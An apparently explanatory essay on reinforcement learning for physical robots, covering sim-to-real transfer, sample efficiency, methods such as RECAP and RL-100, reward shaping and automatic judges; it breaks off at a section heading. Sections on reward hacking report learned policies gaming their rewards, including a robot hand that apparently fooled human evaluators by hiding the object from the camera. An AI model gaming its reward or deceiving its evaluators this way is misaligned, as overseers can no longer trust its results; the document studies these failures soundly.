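Tang and colleagues rated each paper in their survey on a scale of real-world success. Level 0 means testing only in simulation, level 1 limited laboratory conditions, level 2 varied laboratory conditions, level 3 confined real-world conditions, level 4 varied real-world conditions, and level 5 use in a commercial product. They judge four-legged walking to be mature and object handling to be generally less mature, with few uses outside the laboratory. They admit that the ratings are partly subjective, because many papers describe only one real-world trial. The scale also doesn't account for difficulty, so a high rating can mean that the problem was easier.

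Simulators model contact badly, but that probably doesn't fully explain why handling objects transfers less well than walking. A hand makes and breaks contact all over an object, while a foot touches the ground at a few points. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a short version of the survey, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) say that movement on the ground transfers well because its physics is relatively stable and easy to simulate. But they also list grasping, assembly and turning an object in the hand as handling tasks where zero-shot transfer has worked, and turning an object in the hand involves about as much contact as any task could.

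In all these tasks, the designers can list the objects and goals before training starts and write a detailed reward for each, so a simulator can include them all. Learned policies are still poor at picking up and putting down arbitrary objects in open surroundings, even though this looks easier than spinning a cube between the fingers. They do poorly because nobody can model everything that might be lying on a kitchen table. Walking is easier to simulate adequately. The ground varies, but the goal is always to move in a given direction without falling, and randomly generated slopes and steps cover a good part of what the robot will meet.

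Four legs also make mistakes easier to recover from. A four-legged robot that misplaces a foot usually has three others to stand on and can correct the error at the next step, much as the hand could pick its cube up again. Two-legged robots and small drones have less room for error, and Tang and colleagues rate learned control of both as less mature, even though a drone in flight touches nothing. They also mention the price of hardware as a reason. Cheap four-legged robots spread through laboratories, along with shared software, while two-legged ones were too expensive for most groups to risk a fall.

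## Unlimited games and costly trials on real robots

AlphaZero learned shogi from 24 million games. If each game were a one-minute physical trial, the same practice would take one robot 400,000 hours, or about 46 years without a break. A thousand robots could finish in 17 days, but somebody would have to buy, repair and supervise them. The second premise, that trials are nearly free and reset themselves, is false for every robot that practises in the physical world.

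This matters less if a robot needs few trials, and the number needed has become surprisingly small. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), Dong, Hung and colleagues at Stanford University trained a robot arm to succeed in 30 out of 30 tests on each of eight tasks, after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice per task. But people had demonstrated tasks beforehand, corrected the robot while it practised, and put objects back by hand where the robot could not.

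### Sample efficiency and the reset problem

*Sample efficiency* describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given standard. It is separate from the amount of computation, meaning the processors and hours needed to turn that experience into a better policy. For a game program, needing less experience usually also means using less computation, because playing another game requires only computation. For a robot, needing less experience can mean using more computation. For example, a program can reduce the number of trials by storing one minute of robot data and updating its networks on it hundreds of times. OpenAI's robot hand had very poor sample efficiency on the Rubik's Cube, but its designers could accept this because simulating years of experience required only computing time.

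A physical trial also changes the robot's surroundings. After a robot folds a shirt, somebody has to unfold it and put it back in the basket, and after a robot makes coffee, somebody has to refill the beans. Roboticists call this the *reset problem*. If a trial takes 20 seconds and the reset takes 40, the robot spends two thirds of its time waiting. Some resets are easy to automate by having the robot learn two tasks that undo each other, such as placing an orange in a juicer and taking it out. This doesn't work for changes that are hard to undo, such as pouring a drink or creasing a cardboard box.

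Without exact resets, a real robot also loses the ability to compare different actions from the same starting point. The Zioneer Robot Team's *Z-1* (2026) is a training method that makes such comparisons in simulated household tasks. One run brings the robot's hand up to the object, the program copies the complete state of the simulator, and several different continuations start from identical copies. Any difference in the outcomes then comes from how the robot handled the object, not from how it approached it. Across 24 tasks, the full method raised average success by 13.2 percentage points, to 80.6 percent. A real half-folded shirt can't be copied this way, so a real robot has to work out which part of each trial mattered from many trials with different starting points.

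### Reusing old trials and sharing them between robots

The policy-gradient rule in the first AlphaGo improves the policy that played the game. Each update changes the policy, so the program needs new games. Such methods are called *on-policy*, and they suit a learner that can play unlimited games.

*Off-policy* methods can learn from trials that an older policy, another robot or a person produced. Many of them use a *Q-function*, written $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The training program reduces the error

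$$\left(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ is the next state, and $a^*$ is the best action the program can find there. The record that this action in this state led to that result stays true whoever chose the action, so the program can use it again and again.

QT-Opt, a Google system from 2018, learned grasping from several robot arms that practised picking objects out of bins in parallel. One off-policy learner used all their attempts. Using several robots shortens the calendar time but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes large-scale grasping among the early demonstrations of learning on real robots, but adds that most systems before the mid-2020s needed a lot of engineering, task-specific tuning or long training.

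*Offline* learning uses only a fixed log. It typically fails when the Q-function overrates an action missing from the log. The formula then selects that action as $a^*$, and no new trial exposes the mistake. The learner exploits the overestimate as it can in a faulty simulator, so offline methods usually keep the policy close to the behaviour in the log.

### Demonstrations and corrections

Most of the systems in this section reward the robot only for finishing the task. A robot that moves at random will almost never thread a string of lights and plug it in, so it would get no reward and learn nothing. A robot that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials, while one that succeeds 40 percent of the time has a chance above 99 percent.

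Demonstrations supply the first successes. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, and imitation learning trains a policy to copy the recording. Dong and colleagues start reinforcement learning once this policy succeeds in about 40 percent of attempts. A policy that only copies people inherits their slowness and errors, a limit that Lei and colleagues call the "imitation ceiling." Reinforcement learning can exceed this limit because the reward depends on the result, not on resemblance to the demonstrator.

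People can also help during practice. HIL-SERL, a 2024 system, lets an operator take over when the robot is about to fail and adds the corrected movement to the training data. According to Lei and colleagues, it reached perfect success rates on varied tasks, including some with two arms. Lei and colleagues, who were presenting a rival system, also point out that its tests mostly involved short tabletop tasks with restricted movement, such as limited wrist rotation. This matters for folding or pouring, where the wrist has to turn a long way.

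### From RL-100 to twenty minutes of practice

RL-100, the rival system, trains its policy in three stages. The policy first learns by copying demonstrations. Then the robot repeatedly runs the current policy and adds the trials to a growing log, which the program uses to improve the policy offline. Finally, a short phase of online learning targets the remaining failures. Lei and colleagues kept this phase short because it requires the most tuning, resets and safety approvals on real hardware.

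With three-dimensional camera data, imitation alone averaged a 67.8 percent success rate over the tasks, and only 48 percent on pouring and on folding boxes. The offline rounds raised the average to 91.8 percent. After the online phase, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test trials across eight tasks, including 250 in a row on a single task. Reusing logged data therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over imitation. The robots matched or beat skilled human operators' times on several tasks, and a juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. A person still had to watch nearly all the training trials and press a key whenever one succeeded.

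The Stanford method, EXPO-FT, starts from a much larger model, the vision-language-action model π0.5. Retraining such a model by ordinary reinforcement learning after every few seconds of experience would be slow and unstable, so Dong and colleagues have it propose several short action sequences and add a small network that adjusts them by up to a fixed amount. A Q-function scores both the original and the adjusted proposals, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. The small network and the Q-function learn from the reward, while the large model continues its usual imitation training. If the operator steps in, the program replaces the relevant part of the sequence with the operator's movements before storing it.

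The eight tasks included flipping an egg, pushing a flower into a wine bottle and potting a pool ball. The robot took 8,000 to 20,000 steps per task at ten steps a second, which is 13 to 33 minutes of movement. That figure is a fair measure of sample efficiency, but it leaves out the demonstrations, the resets and all the data used to train π0.5. A policy that fails one time in ten would succeed in all 30 trials of a test about 4 percent of the time.

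In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Dong, Hung and colleagues turned to objects that keep moving while the large model computes. The robot practiced each task for at most ten minutes, without human corrections. The table gives successes in 30 trials. "Continuous" means the robot computes its next actions while carrying out the current ones, instead of pausing.

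| Task | Imitation, with pauses | Imitation, continuous | RLPD (no pretrained model) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a block off a rotating plate | 19 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| Balancing a ball on a plate | 8 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Taking an object from a moving arm | 10 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| Kicking a ball past a moving defender | 13 | 16 | 6 | 28 |

The main result is a rise from 42 to 97 percent. Part of that rise does not come from reinforcement learning, because removing the pauses already raises imitation to 60 percent. The remaining 37 points are a large gain for ten minutes of practice. RLPD, an off-policy method with a small network, did badly, but training stopped for every method as soon as one of them reached 30 out of 30. The test therefore measured how fast the methods learned more than how well they could eventually perform, and RLPD might have caught up with more time.

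### RECAP and the espresso machine

The fullest account of robots practising outside short laboratory tasks comes from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. Its method, RECAP, produced the model π\*0.6. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which robots attempt a task, a value function evaluates their actions, and the policy learns from the evaluations.

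The cycle starts from a model that has already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. The researchers train it further on demonstrations of the target task and let it practise. In some trials an expert takes over to correct mistakes. People then label each episode as a success or a failure, and the program derives the reward from that label:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful episode} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed episode} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

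$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. With this reward, the value of a situation in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left, so a policy can improve by succeeding more often or finishing faster.

The value function is a separate network that takes the camera images and the instruction as input. The researchers scale the values for each task to between −1 and 0 and divide this range into 201 bins. The network outputs a probability for each bin rather than a single number, so it can represent both possibilities when a half-folded shirt may be close to completion or about to slide off the table. The researchers train the network to predict the bin that contains the episode's actual result, then take the probability-weighted average of the bins as the value $V$.

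From these values the program computes the *advantage* of an action, which is the critic's verdict $\delta_t$ from actor-critic learning, taken over $N$ steps instead of one and without a discount:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function estimates that a shirt will take another 100 seconds, and one second later the estimate is 98. Counted in seconds, the advantage is −1 − 98 + 100, or +1, because the estimate fell by two seconds while one second passed. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the estimate rises to 120, the advantage is −21.

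RECAP labels each action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The label becomes an extra text input, and the model learns by ordinary supervised training to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. A policy-gradient method would instead push the probability of each action up or down, but the part of π\*0.6 that generates movements does not provide the exact probabilities that such methods need. When the robot works, the input always reads "positive", so failed attempts are still useful because they teach the model what to avoid under that label. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy learned by imitation was reliable but slow, only about 10 percent did.

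There is some theory behind the trick. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and $I$ for the positive label. The improved policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The fraction is above 1 for actions that are more common among the positive examples than in the data as a whole. With $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to the policy given the positive label, which is what the model learns. The program can also leave out the label in part of the training, then combine the policies with and without the label to set $\beta$ above 1. High values of $\beta$ exaggerate the preference and can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

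The table compares the final policies with the same model before it practised. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour. The trial counts for varied laundry and espresso are totals.

| Task and time limit | Practice trials | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 per round, two rounds, no corrections | Up 50% | Above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90%, with failures roughly halved |
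| Double espresso, 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Above 90%, with failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes, 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections per round, two rounds | Doubled | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

For boxes, throughput fell after the first round of practice and rose only after the second. In most of the remaining box failures, the robot ran out of time. The researchers also tried two older reinforcement learning methods on the T-shirt data, but with both they struggled to improve on the policy that had collected it.

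In a separate test, Amin and colleagues targeted one mistake, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 trials, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. They present this as learning without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment. The result shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but is weaker evidence that it can do so without human corrections.

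The company also had the robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping, fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assemble boxes for actual packaging in a factory. On its website, Physical Intelligence describes the espresso run as lasting "an entire day". These runs show endurance under real conditions, but they aren't controlled comparisons. All these results come from the developer's own tests, with its own operators, tasks and success criteria. Amin (2026), the version in the proceedings of the conference *Robotics: Science and Systems*, passed peer review, but reviewers don't repeat the robot experiments.

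### When corrections mislead

RECAP labels every human correction "positive" because it assumes that experts correct well. *ROVE* (2026), from the Chinese company XPENG, found this assumption unreliable for humanoids. In its setup, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset takes control of a humanoid's whole body and both hands just before it fails. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hands back while they adjusted to the robot's posture. A policy that imitated these corrections learned to hesitate too, and did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

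The team kept RECAP's labelling by advantage but changed how the value function treats corrections. The team placed a penalty at the point where the operator stops adjusting and starts making progress, so the awkward takeover counts as part of the failure. It also gave more weight to errors in which the value estimate was too low, which moves the estimate from the average outcome in the data towards the better ones. Over three rounds of practice, success at wiping a whiteboard rose from 45 to 80 percent, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7 to 86.7 percent. These are again a developer's own figures, and they cover only two tasks. Still, they show that a second company got useful results from labelling by advantage on a very different robot, and that human corrections need to be evaluated like any other data.

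### Imagined trials

A robot can also practise in a learned model of the world, much as MuZero searched with a learned model of the rules. DayDreamer, a 2022 project from the University of California, Berkeley, applied this approach to physical robots. Each robot's experience trained a world model to predict the results of its actions, and the policy trained on sequences generated by that model while the robot kept collecting real ones. A four-legged robot learned to walk this way.

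In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to large pretrained models. They used a model that generates both a video of the task being completed and the robot actions meant to produce it. The video was often right when the actions were wrong. A second model, which predicts the results of given actions, generated another video from the same actions. The reward was higher the more closely the two videos matched, pixel by pixel, and the more the final frame resembled a picture of the goal. Reinforcement learning changed only the part of the first model that chooses actions, so training could not raise the reward by altering either video generator.

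On four tasks with a real arm, average success rose from 43.4 to 75.1 percent without any practice on the robot during this stage. The training still relied on real data, as the researchers had collected 490 demonstrations across the tasks. It also brings back the problem of the first premise, because a predictor that is wrong about friction or grip will reward the wrong actions, and freezing it doesn't correct its errors.

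Robots may also be able to adapt without retraining. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *VLRLA* that collecting enough data to update a policy takes tens of minutes to hours. Their model keeps its weights fixed and uses a memory of its earlier attempts and rewards to choose better actions as it works, much as OpenAI's hand adjusted to a particular cube within a trial. On six simulated tasks it had not trained on, its average success rate was 60.6 percent, a modest improvement on the π0.5 model's 53.3 percent.

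### The dispute over human data

Human data seems to help more in robotics than it did in Go. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, but the strongest real-robot results described above all started with human data. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) put the training data of π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours of remote-controlled robot work. A later model, GR00T N1.7, used 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view.

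Robots' dependence on human help may be temporary. The first AlphaGo also needed human games, and its successors dropped them within two years. Legged robots already learn to walk in simulators without demonstrations, and better simulators or world models could extend this to more kinds of manipulation. Human help during practice is also becoming less necessary, as the ten-minute Stanford experiments and the T-shirt folding show. RL-100's robots did some tasks faster than the people who had taught them, so robots that start by learning from people can still surpass them.

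There are reasons to expect robots to keep depending on human data. Self-play gave AlphaZero new problems that grew harder as it improved, but folding laundry has no equivalent. Faster chips allow more games per second, but they don't speed up physical trials. World models learn from recordings of people and robots, so they may only move the dependence on human data to an earlier stage. Limited exploration is another reason. Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's exploration as largely greedy, relying on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions. That suits a policy that already does roughly the right thing, but it gives a robot little chance of discovering a method that nobody has shown it.

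The experiments only partly settle whether robots' need for human data is temporary. The Stanford comparison shows the value of broad prior training, because RLPD had the task demonstrations too but lacked the pretrained model. Its failures therefore don't show how a robot would do without human data. The argument that the need is temporary is strongest for corrections, which some robots already do without. The need seems more likely to last for a first policy in tasks that nobody can simulate well, because the robot must sometimes succeed before it can learn from a reward, and at one trial a minute, succeeding by chance could take too long.

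## Winning as a reward, and rewards that people must write

Every method in the previous section needed someone or something to judge whether a trial had succeeded. AlphaZero did not have this problem, because the result of a chess game is exact, automatic and identical to the goal. Its reward depends only on that result, so losing a queen on the way to checkmate carries no penalty.

Suppose a robot that clears the table after dinner gets a reward of 1 if no dishes are left on the table and 0 otherwise. This reward isn't exact, because the robot gets 0 if it rightly leaves a half-full glass in front of a guest who is still drinking. The reward isn't automatic either. No sensor measures whether a table is clear, so software has to judge that from camera images, which don't show a cup behind the fruit bowl. The reward also differs from the goal, since a robot that sweeps everything onto the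 floor gets the full reward.

The designer can require the dishes to end up in the dishwasher, which rules out sweeping them off the table. But the robot still loses no reward if it spills wine on the carpet, breaks a glass and leaves the pieces, or knocks aside someone's hand as they reach for the salt. Each of these could become a penalty, but somebody has to think of it in advance, find a way to detect it, and decide how large the penalty should be relative to the reward for clearing the table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave cleaning a table as an example of a task for which it is unclear how to build a reward from a robot's sensor readings.

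### Sparse, shaped and surrogate rewards

A *sparse reward* is zero except on success, such as winning a chess game. A *shaped reward* adds points for progress, such as touching a cup. A *surrogate reward* is a measurable reward used in place of the true goal, which nobody can measure or simulate. A reward given only when a table is empty is both sparse and a surrogate.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. It requires no intention to cheat, because the training algorithm just raises a number, and sweeping the dishes off the table is an easy way to raise it. Comparing the reward with the actual result distinguishes hacking from incompetence. A robot that drops a plate halfway to the dishwasher gets a low reward and a bad result, while one that sweeps the dishes off the table gets a high reward and a bad result. More practice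 usually helps the first robot but only makes the second sweep faster.

### Points for getting closer

A sparse reward helps only once a robot sometimes succeeds. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a toy brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm made no progress. When they added 0.125 points for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres, the arm learned to grasp but not to stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

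While designing this reward, the researchers ran into several unexpected failures. In one, a case of reward hacking in the strict sense, the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because they had calculated the brick's height from the wrong point on it. In another, rewarding the arm for reaching and grasping taught it a grip that was useless for stacking.

The third failure is harder to classify. The arm held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published point values, holding the brick could earn at most 0.5 per step, or 75 points in a trial of 150 steps, while policies that stacked reliably scored above 100. If the values were similar at the time, the arm was earning less than it could have. That is closer to incompetence, though the designers caused it by adding the extra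 points that led the arm to keep holding the brick.

Popov and colleagues also avoided the extra points by starting each trial somewhere along the path of an already trained controller, so some trials began close to success. The sparse reward was then enough, and every training run succeeded within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated arms. On a physical robot, a person or an existing policy has to bring the arm to each starting point, so the method replaces some of the work of writing a reward with resetting the arm.

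### Which added rewards are safe

Some added rewards can never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this holds whenever the addition has the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The function $\Phi$, called a *potential*, assigns a number to every state. The designer chooses it, usually as a rough measure of how close the state is to the goal. The robot gains points for moving to a state of higher potential and loses them for moving back. The theorem's converse is that, without further assumptions about the task, no other addition that depends only on the state, the action and the next state is guaranteed to be safe, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the whole reward.

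The proof is short. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The robot has no influence on $\Phi(s_0)$, since the episode starts there. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the other term disappears too. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, and their ranking stays as it was.

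*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, gives a small example. A cyclist starts at the first of four places in a row. Each move between neighbouring places loses 1 point, and the last move, from the fourth place to the goal, earns 100. There is no discount. To speed up learning, the designer either adds 3 points for every move forwards along the row, or uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places and 9 for the goal. With the potentials, a move forwards along the row still earns an extra 3 points, but a move backwards loses an extra 3. The table gives the cyclist's total points. A detour is one move back and one forwards again.

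| Reward | Straight to the goal | One detour | Ten detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Plus 3 for each move forwards | 106 | 107 | 116 |
| Plus the difference in potential | 106 | 104 | 86 |

With the plain bonus, every detour earns a point, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Using the potentials instead means that every detour loses 2 points, as in the original task. The goal's potential of 9 is harmless here because there is no discount and every episode ends in the same place. It would matter if an episode could also end by running out of time, which is why *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires a potential of zero in all final states.

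Randløv and Alstrøm made the mistake of using a plain bonus in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes. They rewarded a learning program for steering a bicycle towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for steering away, and the bicycle circled near the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A household robot that got one point for each cup it put in the dishwasher could similarly earn more points by taking cups out and putting them back.

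### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy, not how quickly a robot finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount by steering exploration away from useful states. A good potential is close to the optimal value function. RECAP's advantage uses a learned value function in a similar way.

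More importantly, shaping under the theorem preserves the designer's original objective, including its omissions. If the original reward doesn't account for broken glass, neither does any shaped version.

In practice, many designers do without the guarantee that bonuses won't change the best policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of simulated humanoid running, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee. These bonuses were good enough because somebody watched the result and adjusted them. Language models can now write reward functions, but this doesn't restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards lack it, and that bonuses repeated at every step can favour policies that delay finishing.

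Using large models to supply the potential is more promising. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses a learned estimate of a robot's progress, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model that interprets images. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may learn more slowly, but its best policy is unchanged. Both methods still need a reliable signal of final success, to which they add the potential.

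### People as judges

A person can often recognize a good result without being able to define it. Christiano and colleagues used this ability to train simulated robots without a written reward. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to assign a reward $\hat r$ to each step so that the totals predict these choices:

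$$\hat P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of $\hat r$ over the two clips. If the totals differ by 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the higher-scoring clip 73 percent of the time. The robot meanwhile trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards, and its new attempts provide new clips to compare. The researchers trained three reward models in parallel and preferred to ask about pairs on which the three disagreed.

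The method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks, using about 700 comparisons. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the same work, reports that writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

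The announcement also describes the best-known case of a robot exploiting its human evaluators. The robot's task was to grasp an object, but the evaluators watched through a camera, so they rewarded a surrogate, whether the robot seemed to be grasping the object from that angle. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

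Other failures came from gaps in the reward model. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly. The early clips did not cover situations that the policy reached later, so the reward model predicted poorly there. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

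The evaluators also could not judge what the video clips did not show, such as motor torque. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize high torque, so the researchers removed that penalty. This limitation matters for a robot that handles wine glasses, because doing that job well depends partly on how hard it grips.

### Progress estimates

Current robot systems mostly rely on a simpler judgement. RECAP and RL-100, for example, give each trial a single label for success or failure. The label is usually accurate, but a robot that drops the cup an inch from the dishwasher gets the same label as one that never finds the cup. Even in table tennis, which has an exact score, the robot Ace received rewards for individual shots.

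Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, grade failed attempts by comparing them with the robot's own successes. A network pretrained on large amounts of video turns the recording of each attempt into a list of numbers, $h_i$. The program groups the successful attempts and computes the squared distance from each failure to the nearest group centre:

$$d_i = \min_{j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

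A success earns a reward of 1. A failure earns between 0 and 1, and earns more if its $d_i$ is small compared with that of other failures. A failure therefore always earns less than a success, which limits the harm if the network evaluates a failure incorrectly.

On the simulated household tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, a policy that had copied a single demonstration per task succeeded 48.9 percent of the time, and SRPO raised this to 99.2 percent. The results depended on how SRPO compared attempts. Learning was slow when Fei and colleagues compared them pixel by pixel, and it stalled at around 85 percent with a general-purpose image network. They also report large gains on five tasks with a real arm, including folding towels and cleaning a whiteboard. In the simulated tasks, though, the simulator decided which attempts had succeeded, and a robot in a real kitchen would need another way to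 judge success.

### How accurate automatic judges are

The obvious candidate is a *vision-language model*, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. Given a recording of the robot and the instruction, it can produce a score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Scores ranged from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion), and a person had checked the correct score for each recording.

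Recordings of robots mostly show successes, so the researchers had to create artificial failures. They paired a successful video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or cut the video off early. They used 45,072 examples to train two judges of their own. Without the artificial failures, the smaller judge's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

| Model | Average error on the five-point scale |
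|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

For comparison, if all five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 points on average. Errors also varied widely between sets of recordings. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.1 points on one set of pick-and-place recordings and by 1.4 on recordings of two arms unfolding a towel. The general-purpose models in the test date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

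Some of the mistakes were basic. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had missed the handle and left a drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the first video, it answered that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled, apparently filling in what usually happens next.

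### What a bad judge does to a policy

Lee and colleagues then used three judges to train a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The table shows the success rates in 20 trials after training.

| Judge during training | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
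| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gaps between the person and RoboReward 8B could be due to chance. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task, ten successes against two, is harder to attribute to chance. A difference of only 0.24 points in average error went with very different policies. In simulation, where the researchers could test many versions of a judge, the judge's accuracy also correlated strongly (0.83) with the final success rate.

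One reason may be that wrong approvals do the most damage while the robot still fails most of the time. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge approves every success but also one failure in ten. In 100 attempts, a robot with a 5 percent success rate then gets about 5 rewards for successes and 9.5 for failures, so about two thirds of its rewards reinforce failures. At a success rate of 40 percent, where Dong and colleagues begin reinforcement learning, that share is 13 percent. Good demonstrations raise the starting success rate, so they reduce the harm from the judge's errors as well as shortening the robot's practice.

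These success rates don't show whether the robot trained with Gemini was hacking its reward or failing to learn. If the judge's scores rose while the success rate stayed low, the robot had learned to exploit the judge. If the scores also stayed low or were erratic, the reward signal was too noisy to learn from. Developers who use automatic judges need to record both the judge's scores and the actual success rate, so a person still has to check some of the trials.

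The RoboReward score depends only on how well the final state matches the instruction, so even a perfect judge would ignore spilled wine if the instruction didn't mention it. If the arm brushes past a person's hand on its way to the drawer, the final image still shows an open drawer and the score is 5.

### The case for more human feedback

If human judges work best, one could use more of them, which takes less work than it sounds. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, training lasted 6,000 steps and a trial at most 70, so a person could have supplied all the rewards in not much more than a hundred verdicts if most trials ran to full length. Judges also don't have to foresee every accident, because someone who sees a robot break a glass will mark the trial as a failure even if the designer never considered that possibility. Continued feedback also addresses the Pong failure, because people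 can judge new behaviour as it appears.

More feedback helps most with random mistakes, such as evaluators occasionally pressing the wrong key, because additional labels average the errors out. The hand in front of the camera caused a different kind of error, because it was likely to fool everyone who saw it from that angle in the same way. More labels from that angle would have trained the reward model more strongly to score the trick as a grasp. The researchers needed a better view. With physical robots, they could add cameras or force sensors, or inspect the object afterwards.

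Feedback also covers only what happens during practice. In a hundred trials of clearing a table, a child may never reach across it, and feedback on those trials won't teach the robot what to do when one does. The designers can stage such situations, but then they must again list in advance what could go wrong. Some of those items are better written as separate limits than as points in a reward. Families also differ in what they want, such as whether to save leftovers, so the robot may have to learn the goal from the people it is helping.

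The third premise therefore fails more for some tasks than for others. When a robot folds a box or plugs in a cable, a person can see at a glance whether it succeeded, and few side effects matter, so a label for each trial is almost as good a reward as the result of a chess game. RL-100's perfect test results came from tasks of this kind. Clearing a table among people is much further from chess, because a large part of doing it well is avoiding unwanted side effects.

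## Turn-taking games and physical sports against people

The fourth premise, that the player sees everything and has time to think, fails for almost any robot that works near people. Chess pieces stay where they are while a program computes its move, but when a robot clears a table, a guest's hand keeps moving towards the salt while the robot computes, and the fruit bowl may hide the hand until it is close.

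Sport is a good test of how much this matters because it has a score and strong human opponents but leaves almost no time to think. Two robots trained by reinforcement learning have won against such opponents without using tree search during play. A drone won races against world champions, in results published in 2023, and a table tennis robot won matches against internationally ranked players in 2026.

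### Hidden states and late information

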